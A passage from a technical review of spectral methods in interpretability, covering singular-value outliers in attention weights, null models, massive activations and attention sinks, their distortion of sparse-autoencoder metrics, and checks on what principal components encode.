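For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 5 has the coordinate axes as its eigenvectors. Adding an error of 0.1 to both off-diagonal entries rotates the eigenvectors by about 1°. If the diagonal entries are 10 and 9.9, the same error rotates them by 32°, and the bound is 2, which is too large to exclude any rotation. *Statistical inference for principal components of spiked covariance matrices* (2020) also concludes that inferences about the eigenvectors of outlier eigenvalues in covariance matrices are unreliable when those eigenvalues are too close together.

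The theorem also has a version for subspaces. There, δ is the gap between a group of eigenvalues and all the others, so a group of close outliers can still span a stable subspace. The same holds for singular vectors, which matters for attention heads because many of their singular values can be nearly equal.

### Outliers in attention weights

A newly initialised weight matrix usually has independent random entries, so the same law applies. If an m × n matrix has entries of variance σ², its singular values lie between σ|√n − √m| and σ(√n + √m). For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the range is 0 to 128σ. Training can push singular values beyond these limits.

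Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, looked for such outliers in the query, key, value and output weight matrices of 11 models from six architecture families. They estimated each matrix's noise variance from its median squared singular value and counted every singular value above the resulting Marchenko-Pastur edge as an outlier. In LLaMA-2-7B, the query matrices had an average of 1,519 outliers and the value matrices 1,392, out of 4,096 singular values per matrix.

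These counts are high partly because of how they estimated the noise. They set γ to the longer side of the matrix divided by the shorter, and divided the median by 1 + γ. For a random square matrix, this gives a third of the correct noise level. With that estimate, the standard formula for the edge would classify 31% of that matrix's singular values as outliers. The table compares some of the reported figures with what this procedure would find in random matrices of the same shape. The last two columns give the outliers' share of the sum of all squared singular values.

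| Weights | Shape | Reported outliers | Expected by chance | Reported share | Share by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, Q | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,519 | about 1,290 | 88% | 72% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, V | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,392 | about 1,290 | 79% | 72% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, Q | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,535 | about 1,290 | 90% | 72% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, K | 1,024 × 4,096 | 341 | about 135 | 75% | 25% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, V | 1,024 × 4,096 | 219 | about 135 | 43% | 25% |

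The trained matrices have more outlying singular values than chance would produce, but most of those labelled as outliers would be there without training. LLaMA-3's K and V matrices are smaller than its Q matrices because it uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. V has a low outlier count, but random matrices show a similar drop, and V's share of outliers exceeds chance by 18 percentage points, the same as Q's. This weakens Dewage and colleagues' interpretation of the low count as a sign that learned structure is more diffuse in V. The contrast between K and V is more convincing, because the two matrices have the same shape.

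Dewage and colleagues then tested whether the outliers matter by setting singular values to zero and measuring accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks. HellaSwag and PIQA test common sense, and MMLU tests academic and professional knowledge. Guessing scores about 25% on HellaSwag and MMLU and 50% on PIQA.

| Model | Singular values removed | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | all 112,458 above the edge | 81.4 → 25.6 | 62.7 → 26.9 | 82.3 → 50.8 |
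| LLaMA-1-7B | 139,423 random ones below the edge | 76.1 → 75.4 | 35.2 → 29.2 | 79.3 → 79.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 186,273 random ones below the edge | 76.0 → 71.0 | 45.8 → 32.9 | 79.0 → 75.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 7,013 random ones below the edge, V only | 82.1 → 64.9 | 66.0 → 25.4 | 81.2 → 77.9 |

Removing the outliers destroyed Mistral's performance, but this is hard to compare with the other rows because no model received both kinds of removal across all four types of weights. The removals were also matched by the number of singular values, not by their size. The squared size of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values, as the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows, so deleting the largest ones always changes the weights more than deleting an equal number of others. A fairer control would remove the same total squared size from each part of one model's spectrum. The last row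 is the most surprising, since removing a few thousand supposedly random singular values from V reduced the MMLU score to the level of guessing. Dewage and colleagues conclude that the bulk is not purely noise.

Another measure in the same study, the number of individual weights more than four standard deviations from zero, differs more clearly from chance. In LLaMA-3-8B, Q had 883,337 such weights, compared with about 34,000 expected from Gaussian weights. K had 234,239 and V had 98,866, compared with about 8,500 expected for each. Zeroing these weights lowered MMLU by 21.8 points for K, 17.2 for Q and 4.8 for V. Large weights also recurred at the same residual-stream coordinates. In LLaMA-2-7B, for example, coordinate 2,533 had unusually large query weights in all 32 layers.

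### Small singular values

An outlier can also lie below the bulk. In a random matrix that is not square, every singular value is well above zero, so training can shrink a direction's singular value below the bulk's lower edge. A random square matrix already has singular values close to zero, so outliers cannot appear below its bulk.

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) studied the largest and smallest singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama models. They compared each matrix's right singular vectors, which lie in the space of the layer's inputs, with the principal components of those inputs. For each singular vector, they recorded the highest cosine with any component. In one of BERT's MLP matrices, this cosine exceeded 0.5 for outliers at both ends of the spectrum and was much lower in between. The highest of 768 random cosines in 768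 dimensions would be about 0.1. In attention-output matrices, most singular values fell inside the Marchenko-Pastur range, and the singular vectors overlapped little with the principal components.

In Pythia, the directions with the largest singular values began to align with the inputs within the first 1,000 training steps. Those with the smallest singular values aligned only late in training, and only in the MLP. This alignment shows that training changed the directions, but they may reflect the statistics of the inputs more than the task.

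Staats and colleagues also removed singular values from Pythia's weight matrices, one tenth of the spectrum at a time, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Removing the largest tenth hurt prediction most for every type of matrix. In the MLP matrices, however, removing the smallest tenth hurt prediction more than removing tenths from the middle. Each removal took out the same number of values, and the smallest values contribute least to the matrix's norm, so this result is strong evidence that they carry learned structure.

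The same team also fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning barely changed the final accuracy, but removing it afterwards reduced accuracy sharply. They suggest that fine-tuning works largely through these directions, which the experiment supports for one model and one task. They also suggest that pruning these directions could undo a model's alignment training, but the experiment did not test this.

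A network can also depend on a matrix whose spectrum matches that of a random matrix. Staats and colleagues trained two small image classifiers, one of them with its first two layers frozen at their random initial values. They then removed singular values that made up 80% of the total in those two layers. Accuracy fell from 53.5% to about 50% in the fully trained network, and from 46% to chance level in the one with frozen layers. The frozen layers had learned nothing, but the later layers had learned to depend on their exact random values. An ablation can therefore show that a network uses a direction, but not that training created it.

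### Heavy tails

Some trained matrices have no clear edge between the bulk and the outliers. In a 2021 paper on implicit self-regularization, Martin and Mahoney found that the weights of well-trained networks often have heavy-tailed spectra, in which the number of eigenvalues falls off gradually with size, roughly as a power law. Martin, Peng and Mahoney later used measures of these spectra to predict the quality of trained networks without test data.

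Later results support part of this account. Staats and colleagues trained one image classifier normally and another so that its weights hardly moved from their random starting values, which keeps the spectrum close to Marchenko-Pastur. The first reached 53% accuracy and the second 44%. But departures from the random spectrum varied greatly between matrices of the same transformer, and the attention-output matrices of well-trained models stayed close to random. The presence or absence of a tail in a single matrix is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the whole model. If the tail is smooth and the analyst has to choose a cut-off, it helps to report how the results change with it.

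### Products of weight matrices

The QK and OV matrices are products, so the Marchenko-Pastur law for a single matrix does not describe their spectra. In GPT-2, each head's query and key matrices are 64 × 768, so the product W_QᵀW_K is 768 × 768 with at most 64 non-zero singular values. The other 704 are zero by construction, so a sharp drop after the 64th is not evidence of learning.

The non-zero part of the spectrum is also wider than it would be for a single random matrix. The squared singular values of the product are the eigenvalues of (W_QW_Qᵀ)(W_KW_Kᵀ), and both factors add random spread. For a single random 64 × 768 matrix, the squared singular values range from 0.51 to 1.66 times their mean. For the product of two independent ones, they range from 0.38 to 2.04 times their mean. Chance alone can therefore produce a value of 1.9 times the mean in a product, even though it would look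 like an outlier under the single-matrix law.

*Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog post still marked as work in progress, reports simulations with the same result. It compares this baseline with GPT-2's heads using the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is a squared singular value. The ratio is 64 if all 64 values are equal, close to 1 if a single value dominates, and about 55 for a random product. Most of GPT-2's heads scored close to the random value, though some heads in early layers had clear outliers, and larger models had lower ratios. The leading singular vectors of a typical GPT-2 head may therefore be poorly defined, even if the head as a whole does something useful.

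Softmax attention maps need a separate null model, because even random ones have one singular value far above the rest.

### Eigenvalue signs and copying

Singular values are never negative, so they cannot show whether a head promotes the tokens it attends to or suppresses them. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues proposed using the eigenvalues of the full OV path for this. Let W_E be the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into residual-stream vectors, and W_U the unembedding matrix, which turns those vectors into scores for the next token. The product W_U·W_O·W_V·W_E then gives the effect of attending to each token on the score of every token. If an eigenvector has a positive eigenvalue, attending to that mixture of tokens raises the scores of the same mixture, which suggests copying. A common summary is

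Σλ / Σ|λ|,

which is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative.

A random head scores zero on average, because W_V and −W_V are equally likely and switching between them reverses the sign of every eigenvalue. Baron notes that the eigenvalues of a square matrix with independent random entries spread evenly over a disc in the complex plane. From this, we can estimate that the score of a random head of dimension k typically differs from zero by about 1.5/k. That is 0.02 for a GPT-2 head, which has 64 dimensions, but about 0.4 for a head with four.

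*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) describes a one-layer model with two four-dimensional heads, trained on short sequences in which one of two names appears twice. The model had to output the other name, and it did so perfectly. One head's QK matrix scored −0.65, which Adhikari interprets as strong suppression, but a random head of this size could plausibly produce such a score.

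The OV result is stronger. Adhikari describes one head as pure copying, without inversion or rotation, which requires positive real eigenvalues. Well under 1% of random 4 × 4 Gaussian matrices have four positive real eigenvalues. The other head had a mixture of positive real eigenvalues and complex ones with negative real parts. He checked this against the heads' outputs. The copying head's output aligned best with the sum of the two names' directions, and the other head's with the correct name's direction minus the incorrect one's, so adding the two outputs cancels most of the incorrect name. The eigenvalues' signs therefore agreed with the heads' behaviour, though the model had a vocabulary of only eight tokens.

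Positive eigenvalues do not guarantee copying, because the eigenvectors of a non-symmetric matrix need not be at right angles. The matrix with rows (−1, −4) and (2, 5) has eigenvalues 1 and 3, which give a perfect copying score of 1, but attending to the first token lowers that token's score by 1 and raises the other's by 2. The diagonal of the matrix gives each token's effect on itself, so it is worth checking as well.

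### Eigenvectors of bilinear layers

Weights are harder to interpret in an MLP, because the nonlinear function lies between its two matrices. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid the problem by changing the layer. A bilinear layer multiplies the input x by two matrices, W and V, and then multiplies the two results coordinate by coordinate. Its output along any chosen direction is exactly xᵀQx for some symmetric matrix Q, which we can compute from the weights. If Q has eigenvectors vᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ, the output is

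Σλᵢ(vᵢᵀx)².

Each eigenvector is therefore an input pattern that raises or lowers the output by an amount that depends only on how strongly the pattern is present. The pattern's sign doesn't matter because of the square.

Pearce and colleagues trained such layers to recognise handwritten digits. For each digit, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were far from zero. The leading eigenvectors looked like strokes of the digit, and keeping only a few per digit hardly changed the accuracy. Across five training runs, the top eigenvectors had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, so they did not come from the random starting weights. Similarities in the images could still account for some of the agreement between runs.

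In a further test, a network had to decide whether an image resembled a hidden target image or its negative. The single dominant eigenvector, computed from the weights alone, recovered the target. Pearce and colleagues also used eigenvectors to construct patterns that, when added to an image, make the network misclassify the digit. These patterns reduced accuracy much more than the same pixel values in random order did. Without regularisation, the eigenvectors showed overfitting by concentrating on stray pixels near the edges of the images, and patterns confined to those pixels could cause misclassification.

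In a small language model, they found a circuit that responds to phrases such as "not bad". Its output depends on a negation feature and a negative-sentiment feature occurring together, and its matrix Q has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Simple algebra explains the pair. If the output is the product of two features a and b, then

ab = (a + b)²/4 − (a − b)²/4,

which has one positive and one equally large negative eigenvalue. Neither eigenvector corresponds to negation or sentiment alone, so labelling them separately would miss the point. The two together predicted the circuit's activity with a correlation of 0.66, which rose to 0.76 when it was active.

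Pearce and colleagues chose this example because it was clear, but most of the output features they examined correlated above 0.75 with an approximation built from two eigenvectors. In deep models, the method has to start from a set of meaningful output directions, which they obtained by training a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations into many rarely active features). The method is exact only for bilinear layers, and most current language models use other nonlinear functions.

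### Building a null model

A formula such as the Marchenko-Pastur edge is convenient, but its assumptions rarely hold exactly. A simulated null model can keep the properties that are not in question and randomise the rest. Which properties we keep depends on the alternative explanation we want to rule out.

| Null model | What it preserves | What an excess over it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network, same inputs | architecture, initialisation and input statistics | training changed the spectrum |
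| Trained weights, shuffled within each matrix | the values of the weights | their arrangement matters |
| Activations, with each coordinate shuffled separately across inputs | the variance of each coordinate | coordinates vary together |
| Network retrained on shuffled labels | inputs and training procedure | the structure depends on the real task |

Shuffled weights are especially useful when a few weights are extreme, since a single huge entry produces a large singular value wherever it is in the matrix. For activations from text, shuffling individual tokens also destroys the similarity between neighbouring tokens, which makes the null spectrum too narrow. Shifting each coordinate along the text by a different random distance, wrapping around at the end, keeps most of that similarity.

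A test might then proceed as follows:

1. Choose the statistic before looking at the results, such as the largest singular value or the number above a fixed cut-off.
2. Build null matrices with exactly the same dimensions. For a QK or OV matrix, randomise the two factors separately and then multiply them.
3. Rescale each null matrix to the same sum of squared entries as the trained one, because weight decay may have shrunk the trained weights. For a product, rescale the factors before multiplying.
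4. Apply the whole analysis to the null matrices, including any centring and any estimate of the noise level. This step would have exposed the high false-positive rate in the attention-weight study.
5. Repeat with many random seeds. If the real value exceeds all of 99 null values, the chance of this happening without a real effect is 1 in 100. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so one or two would still pass by luck.
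6. Add a direction of known strength to a null matrix and check that the analysis finds it. Otherwise, a negative result may only mean that the test was too weak.
7. Compare leading subspaces across independently trained networks, in a space that they share, such as the input pixels or the vocabulary. If only one trained network exists, compare estimates from separate halves of the data, which tests sampling error but not dependence on the training run.

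## Computing principal components when a few activations are huge

A principal component can pass every test against chance and still reveal little about the text a model is processing. In the middle layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the first principal component (PC1) holds about 93% of the variance of the residual stream, compared with about 4% in untrained copies of the model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports PC1 shares of 70% to 99.9% in the middle layers of ten language models. Most of that variance comes from a few tokens, often just the first one in each text, where a handful of coordinates take enormous values. Anyone who runs principal component analysis (PCA) on a language model has to decide how to handle these values.

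### The steps of the analysis

The first step is to choose a layer and an exact point within it, commonly the residual stream after the layer has added its attention and MLP outputs and before the next layer normalises it. Results from one layer are weak evidence about another, because PC1's share can change greatly between layers. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that it was 5% for the token embeddings, 21% after the second layer, 93% after the fourth, 45% after the eleventh and 6% after the final normalisation.

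Padding tokens only bring the texts in a batch to a common length, so they should stay out of the analysis. PC1's share of the variance can change from 97% to 3% depending on the length of the texts, whether the tokenizer adds a special start token, and whether the sample includes the first position, so these details are worth recording.

The mean to subtract is the mean of the tokens used, so it needs to be recomputed if some tokens are later dropped. Many models run in float16, a 16-bit format that cannot hold numbers above 65,504, so squaring any activation of 256 or more overflows. Delisle and Tan computed their covariance matrices in 64-bit precision. Scaling is a harder decision because it depends on what the large values are for.

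The last step is to split the data by document and compare the components from the two halves. Massive activations make PC1 nearly identical in both, because the same coordinates are huge in each half. A cosine near 1 rules out sampling error, but it is more useful to compare the later components, or the leading ones after removing the large values.

### How massive activations arise

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) loosely defines a massive activation as one that exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. Short inputs produced at most four massive activations out of some 40,000, all in coordinates 1,415 and 2,533, at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Dewage and colleagues also found unusually large query weights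 at coordinate 2,533 in every layer. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, massive activations occur only at the first token, but in Mixtral-8x7B they also occur at punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of".

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced the sudden appearance of these values to one or two early MLPs. Because later layers only add to the residual stream, the values stay there until a layer near the end adds nearly opposite ones. In LLaMA2-7B, the second layer's MLP writes them and the 31st layer's MLP cancels them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that they emerge within a single layer and then keep a stable direction, which is why much the same PC1 can dominate most of the network.

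An MLP in these models multiplies its input by two matrices, applies a smooth nonlinear function to one of the results, and then multiplies the two results coordinate by coordinate. For the affected tokens in LLaMA2-7B, the nonlinear function changes almost nothing, so the MLP acts like the bilinear layers that Pearce and colleagues studied. Output coordinate k is then roughly hᵀSₖh, where h is the normalised input and Sₖ is a symmetric matrix computed from the weights. For the coordinates with massive activations, Sₖ has one eigenvalue λ far larger than the rest. If s is its eigenvector, θ the angle between s and h, and d the number of coordinates, the output is approximately

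λ(sᵀh)² = λd cos²θ,

because normalisation gives h a length of √d. With 4,096 coordinates, an input in a random direction produces about λ on average, and a perfectly aligned one produces 4,096λ. The affected coordinates share almost the same s, so they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

This account may not fit every model. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an assumption behind one 2026 explanation roughly holds in only one of the six models it examines. It finds instead that a single coordinate of the MLP's input controls massive activations, which appear once that coordinate passes a threshold. The two accounts are compatible if s is concentrated on that coordinate.

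### From massive activations to attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention whatever its content. Massive activations produce sinks through the normalisation step before each attention module, which rescales a token's vector h to √d·h/‖h‖. Suppose a token has one coordinate of 2,600, one of 1,500 and 4,094 of about 0.2. After normalisation, the two large coordinates are about 55 and 32, and the others are about 0.004. In an ordinary token, coordinates of 0.2 would become about 1. The normalised vector is therefore almost the same whatever the token was, and so are its key and value.

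Attention heads can learn queries that match this fixed key. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that queries tend to have a positive cosine with the keys of massive-activation tokens and a negative cosine with the keys of other tokens. Softmax then exaggerates the difference. If the first token scores 1 and fifty others score −4 each, the first token receives 75% of the attention.

A sink is useful because a head's attention weights must sum to one even if no token is relevant. The head can attend to a sink token, whose value vector is nearly constant, and so add little or nothing that depends on the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also find that sinks bias some heads towards nearby tokens.

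### Why a few tokens dominate the variance

Suppose a fraction p of tokens are shifted by a distance m along one direction, and everything else has a total variance of V. The shift adds a variance of p(1 − p)m² along that direction, so PC1's share is approximately

w = p(1 − p)m² / (p(1 − p)m² + V).

If one token in 100 is shifted by 50 times √V, then w is 96%. Centring does not help, because these tokens move the mean by only 1% of the shift. If every token had the same shift, p would be 1 and centring would remove the shift.

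The formula also predicts that PC1's share depends on text length. If each text has a fixed number of massive-activation tokens, making the texts four times as long divides p by four and w/(1 − w) by about four. Delisle and Tan report shares of 87.6%, 66.6% and 33.0% in Pythia-160M for contexts of 128, 512 and 2,049 tokens, which give w/(1 − w) of 7.1, 2.0 and 0.49. This is close to the prediction, although the longest contexts also joined several texts together. Two analysts using different context lengths could therefore report very different shares for the same layer of the same model.

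Leaving out the first position has very different effects across models:

| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token added | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start token added | 8.8% | 8.7% |

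In GPT-2, and in Llama with its usual start token, the problem is almost entirely at the first position. In Pythia, Qwen, and Llama without its start token, other tokens also have massive activations. The same model can therefore need different treatment depending on a tokenizer setting. In Gemma, leaving out all special tokens reduced the share to 14.9%. Selecting tokens by their identity or activation norm is safer than selecting them by position, because some software pads texts on the left, which may put padding at position zero instead of the start token.

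Tokenization may also partly explain a difference between model families in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), which applied PCA to the activations of individual words in sentences. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few components explained 90% or 95% of the variance. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2, the number needed fell gradually instead. Llama and Gemma place a start token before the sentence, and the massive activations fall on that token, so an analysis of words leaves them out. GPT-2 doesn't add one, so they fall on the sentence's first word, which would make GPT-2's representations of words look far more compressed than they are.

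### Distorted scores for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a set of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation vector from only a few of them. Delisle and Tan mostly used autoencoders with four times as many features as activation coordinates and at most 64 active features per token.

A standard score is the fraction of variance that the reconstruction leaves unexplained. Let U be this fraction overall, U₁ the fraction along PC1 and U₂ the fraction in all other directions. The squared errors along PC1 and at right angles to it add up, so

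U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂.

The autoencoders rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so U₁ is close to zero and

U₂ ≈ U/(1 − w).

For GPT-2, w is about 0.97, so a reported 0.4% of unexplained variance is 0.004/0.03, or about 13%, of the variance outside PC1. The direct measurement was 14.1%. The correction factor, 1/(1 − w), rises steeply as w approaches 1, from 33 at 0.97 to 1,000 at 0.999, so w must be measured to several decimal places. The same correction applies to any reconstruction that reproduces PC1 accurately, including one that keeps only the first few principal components.

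Delisle and Tan also tested whether the same features appear when training starts from a different random seed. They counted a feature as recurring if another run contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. They ranked features by how much the language model's loss rose when they set the feature to zero. One would expect the most important features to recur most often, but in seven of the ten models the top 50 recurred less often than features in general. The table gives nine of the models:

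| Model | PC1 share | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside PC1 | Recurring, all features | Recurring, top 50 | Top 50 after removing PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 47% | 5.5% | 73% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 47% | 47.5% | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 49% | 13% | 83% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 63% | 6% | 92% |
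| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 62% | 4% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 66% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 48% | 6% | 99.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 58% | 87% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 58% | 92% | 94.5% |

In the tenth, Llama-3.1-70B, removing PC1 raised the recurrence of the top 50 from 38% to 84%.

The instability arises because an autoencoder can build PC1 in many equally good ways. Let v be the unit vector along PC1 and u any unit vector at right angles to it. Two features at 60° to v, on opposite sides, are 0.5v + 0.866u and 0.5v − 0.866u. Their sum is v, whichever u the training run finds. To rebuild a token at 1,000v, the autoencoder can activate both features with strength 1,000. Setting the first to zero leaves 500v − 866u, so the reconstruction gains a huge component along u that the original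 activation lacked. The loss rises sharply, which makes the feature look important.

Two experiments support this explanation. Removing only the part of each top-50 feature perpendicular to PC1 reproduced at least 71% of the rise in loss in every model tested. Adding a small penalty on the features' strengths, which favours a single feature along v over several slanted ones, raised the recurrence of GPT-2's top 50 from 6% to 95%. The ablation method also contributes. When Delisle and Tan set GPT-2's active features to other non-zero values instead of zero, 83% of the top 50 recurred, though in Pythia-1.4B only 27.5% did.

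Their main remedy is to subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the autoencoder on the rest, and add the component back before the language model continues. This reduced the unexplained variance outside PC1 by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1% to 5% in the other models tested. It did not make features more reproducible overall; the rate across all features stayed between 44% and 68%. Interpretability, measured by how well descriptions of the top features predicted their activity, improved in five models but worsened in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

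### What happens when the large values are removed

The direction is large because the model uses it. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero in the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations caused no drop. Setting the massive activations to their average values also left accuracy unchanged, so the model depends on their presence but hardly on how they vary between texts.

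Delisle and Tan's results are compatible with this, although replacing PC1 scores with their average raised the loss from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B. They averaged over all tokens, most of which have no massive activations, so the replacement nearly deleted the massive activations. Using the average for each position instead restored Llama's loss to 2.60. Qwen's loss was still 4.44, as one would expect if its massive activations do not stay at fixed positions.

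PC1 nevertheless carries little information about the content of a text. On four text-classification tasks, removing PC1 from the full activations changed classifier accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Classifiers that used only PC1 averaged 38% to 40% accuracy, not far above the roughly 35% expected from guessing.

Massive activations are not necessary for language modelling, although an existing model may fail without them. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that models trained with explicit bias vectors in their attention modules did not develop massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that changing the normalisation can suppress massive activations while keeping attention sinks, and that either can be suppressed without making the model worse at predicting text.

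### Outlier dimensions in the last layer

Large values in the last layer have a different role. In each of eight models, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found between 4 and 38 last-layer coordinates with extreme values on at least half of 50,000 passages (*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*). Massive activations, by contrast, occur at only a few tokens and mostly disappear before the last layer.

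When Macocco and colleagues set the 36 outlier dimensions of Pythia-12B to zero, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 43.0% to 34.3%, while zeroing random dimensions had almost no effect. Without the outlier dimensions, the model also predicted 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504. When they kept only the outlier dimensions, it predicted "the" for 15,272 of the passages. These dimensions therefore push the model towards common words, and the other dimensions can outweigh them when a rarer word fits the context.

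Five of the eight models followed this pattern. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, removing the outlier dimensions hardly changed accuracy. In Stable-12B, removing them reduced accuracy sharply, but the model then predicted fewer distinct tokens, not more. The function of a large coordinate therefore has to be tested in each model.

A coordinate with a similarly large value on every input mostly affects the mean, so centring the activations before PCA removes much of its influence. It can still dominate an uncentred second-moment matrix. Large coordinates can also distort cosine similarities, whether or not their values vary across inputs.

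### Choosing a remedy

The right treatment depends on whether the analyst wants to describe ordinary tokens or feed altered activations back into the model.

| Treatment | Effect on the components | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping tokens with massive activations | the components describe the remaining tokens | everything about the dropped tokens |
| Removing PC1 | the second component becomes the first | ordinary variation along the same direction |
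| Dividing each activation vector by its length | each token has a similar influence | differences in length |
| Standardising each coordinate | extreme coordinates no longer dominate | the original scale of the coordinates |
| Whitening | all variances become equal | the ranking of components by variance |

Dropping the tokens with huge activations is the simplest choice when the goal is to describe ordinary text. In two earlier layers of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan tried cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median vector length. All three removed the same 0.8% of tokens and reduced PC1's share of the variance from over 99% to under 3%. In a later layer, the cut-off of 20 removed nothing, so the number of tokens removed is worth reporting. An autoencoder trained without these tokens fails on them when they appear in its input. In GPT-2, running the model on such an autoencoder's reconstructions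 gave a loss of 5.32, compared with 4.11 for one trained on all tokens.

Removing PC1 keeps every token and is easy to reverse, so it is the better choice when the activations have to go back into the model. Removing that one component may be enough. In Pythia-160M, it raised the recurrence of the top 50 features from 4% to 86%, and removing up to 49 more components never raised it above 90%. But in a layer without massive activations, PC1 may be the structure the analyst is looking for, so it is important to first check that a few tokens with very long vectors produce most of PC1's variance.

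Dividing by length limits the influence of each token, so 1% of tokens can contribute only about 1% of the total squared length. It also discards any information in the lengths. For autoencoders, a version of this method that also subtracts the average across coordinates made little difference in GPT-2, but raised the unexplained variance outside PC1 from 32% to 47% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Standardising each coordinate can instead magnify coordinates that barely vary and may contain mostly noise.

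Whitening rescales the data so that every principal component has equal variance. Full whitening is useless before PCA because the covariance matrix becomes the identity, leaving no leading component to find. Whitening can still help an autoencoder. In Qwen-2.5-7B, partial whitening reduced the error outside PC1 by 39%, compared with 38% for removing PC1, but more than doubled the total error. The gains may be similar because partial whitening shrank PC1 while keeping most other components in nearly their original proportions. Before rescaling, the method added a constant equal to 0.01% of PC1's variance to every component's variance. This constant is about 300 times the average variance of the components outside PC1, so it determined the rescaling for most of them.

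## Checking what a leading activation component encodes

Once the massive activations are removed, the leading components may describe how a model's responses differ between ordinary texts. PCA gives each component a direction and each input a score, but the analyst has to supply the label. Almost any list of high-scoring inputs has something in common, so a plausible label is easy to find and is weak evidence of what the component encodes. A good label has to explain the scores better than the alternatives do, and also predict what happens when someone changes the activations along the component.

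### Finding a label

The score of an activation x on component v is vᵀ(x − μ). A good start is to sort the inputs by score and read both ends of the list, together with a random sample from the middle, because the extremes can be unusual. In a set of 100,000 tokens, the 20 highest scores cover 0.02% of the data and may all come from one odd document. A token's activation also depends on the text before it, so the reader needs to see that text too.

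In a language model, one can also project the component onto the vocabulary by multiplying v by the unembedding matrix W_U. Ignoring the final normalisation, this shows how much adding v to the final residual stream would raise or lower each token's score. If most of the top tokens are French words, the component may push the model towards French. Any vector, even a random one, will rank some tokens highest, so the top scores should be compared with those from random vectors of the same length. The projection is less informative in early layers, because later layers can transform the component before it reaches the output.

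The next step is to correlate the scores with nuisance variables, such as a token's length, frequency and position, the length of the text and its source. Suppose an analyst labels a component "formality" because its scores have a correlation of 0.6 with how formal a word is. The scores also have a correlation of 0.8 with word length, and formality and length have a correlation of 0.7 with each other. With length held constant, the correlation between score and formality is

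(0.6 − 0.8 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.7²)) ≈ 0.09,

so the label explains almost nothing that word length does not.

The last step is to write the label down as a prediction and test it on new data. Pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect are especially useful. Here, one would compare formal and informal words of equal length, then long and short words that are equally formal.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a similar method on three chat models. They prompted each model to play 275 characters and averaged the middle-layer residual stream over its responses for each character, separately for full and partial role-play. This gave 377 to 463 vectors per model, and they then ran PCA on these vectors. Characters such as the evaluator and consultant lay at one end of PC1, and bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. Lu and colleagues therefore guessed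 that PC1 measured similarity to the helpful Assistant that the models normally play.

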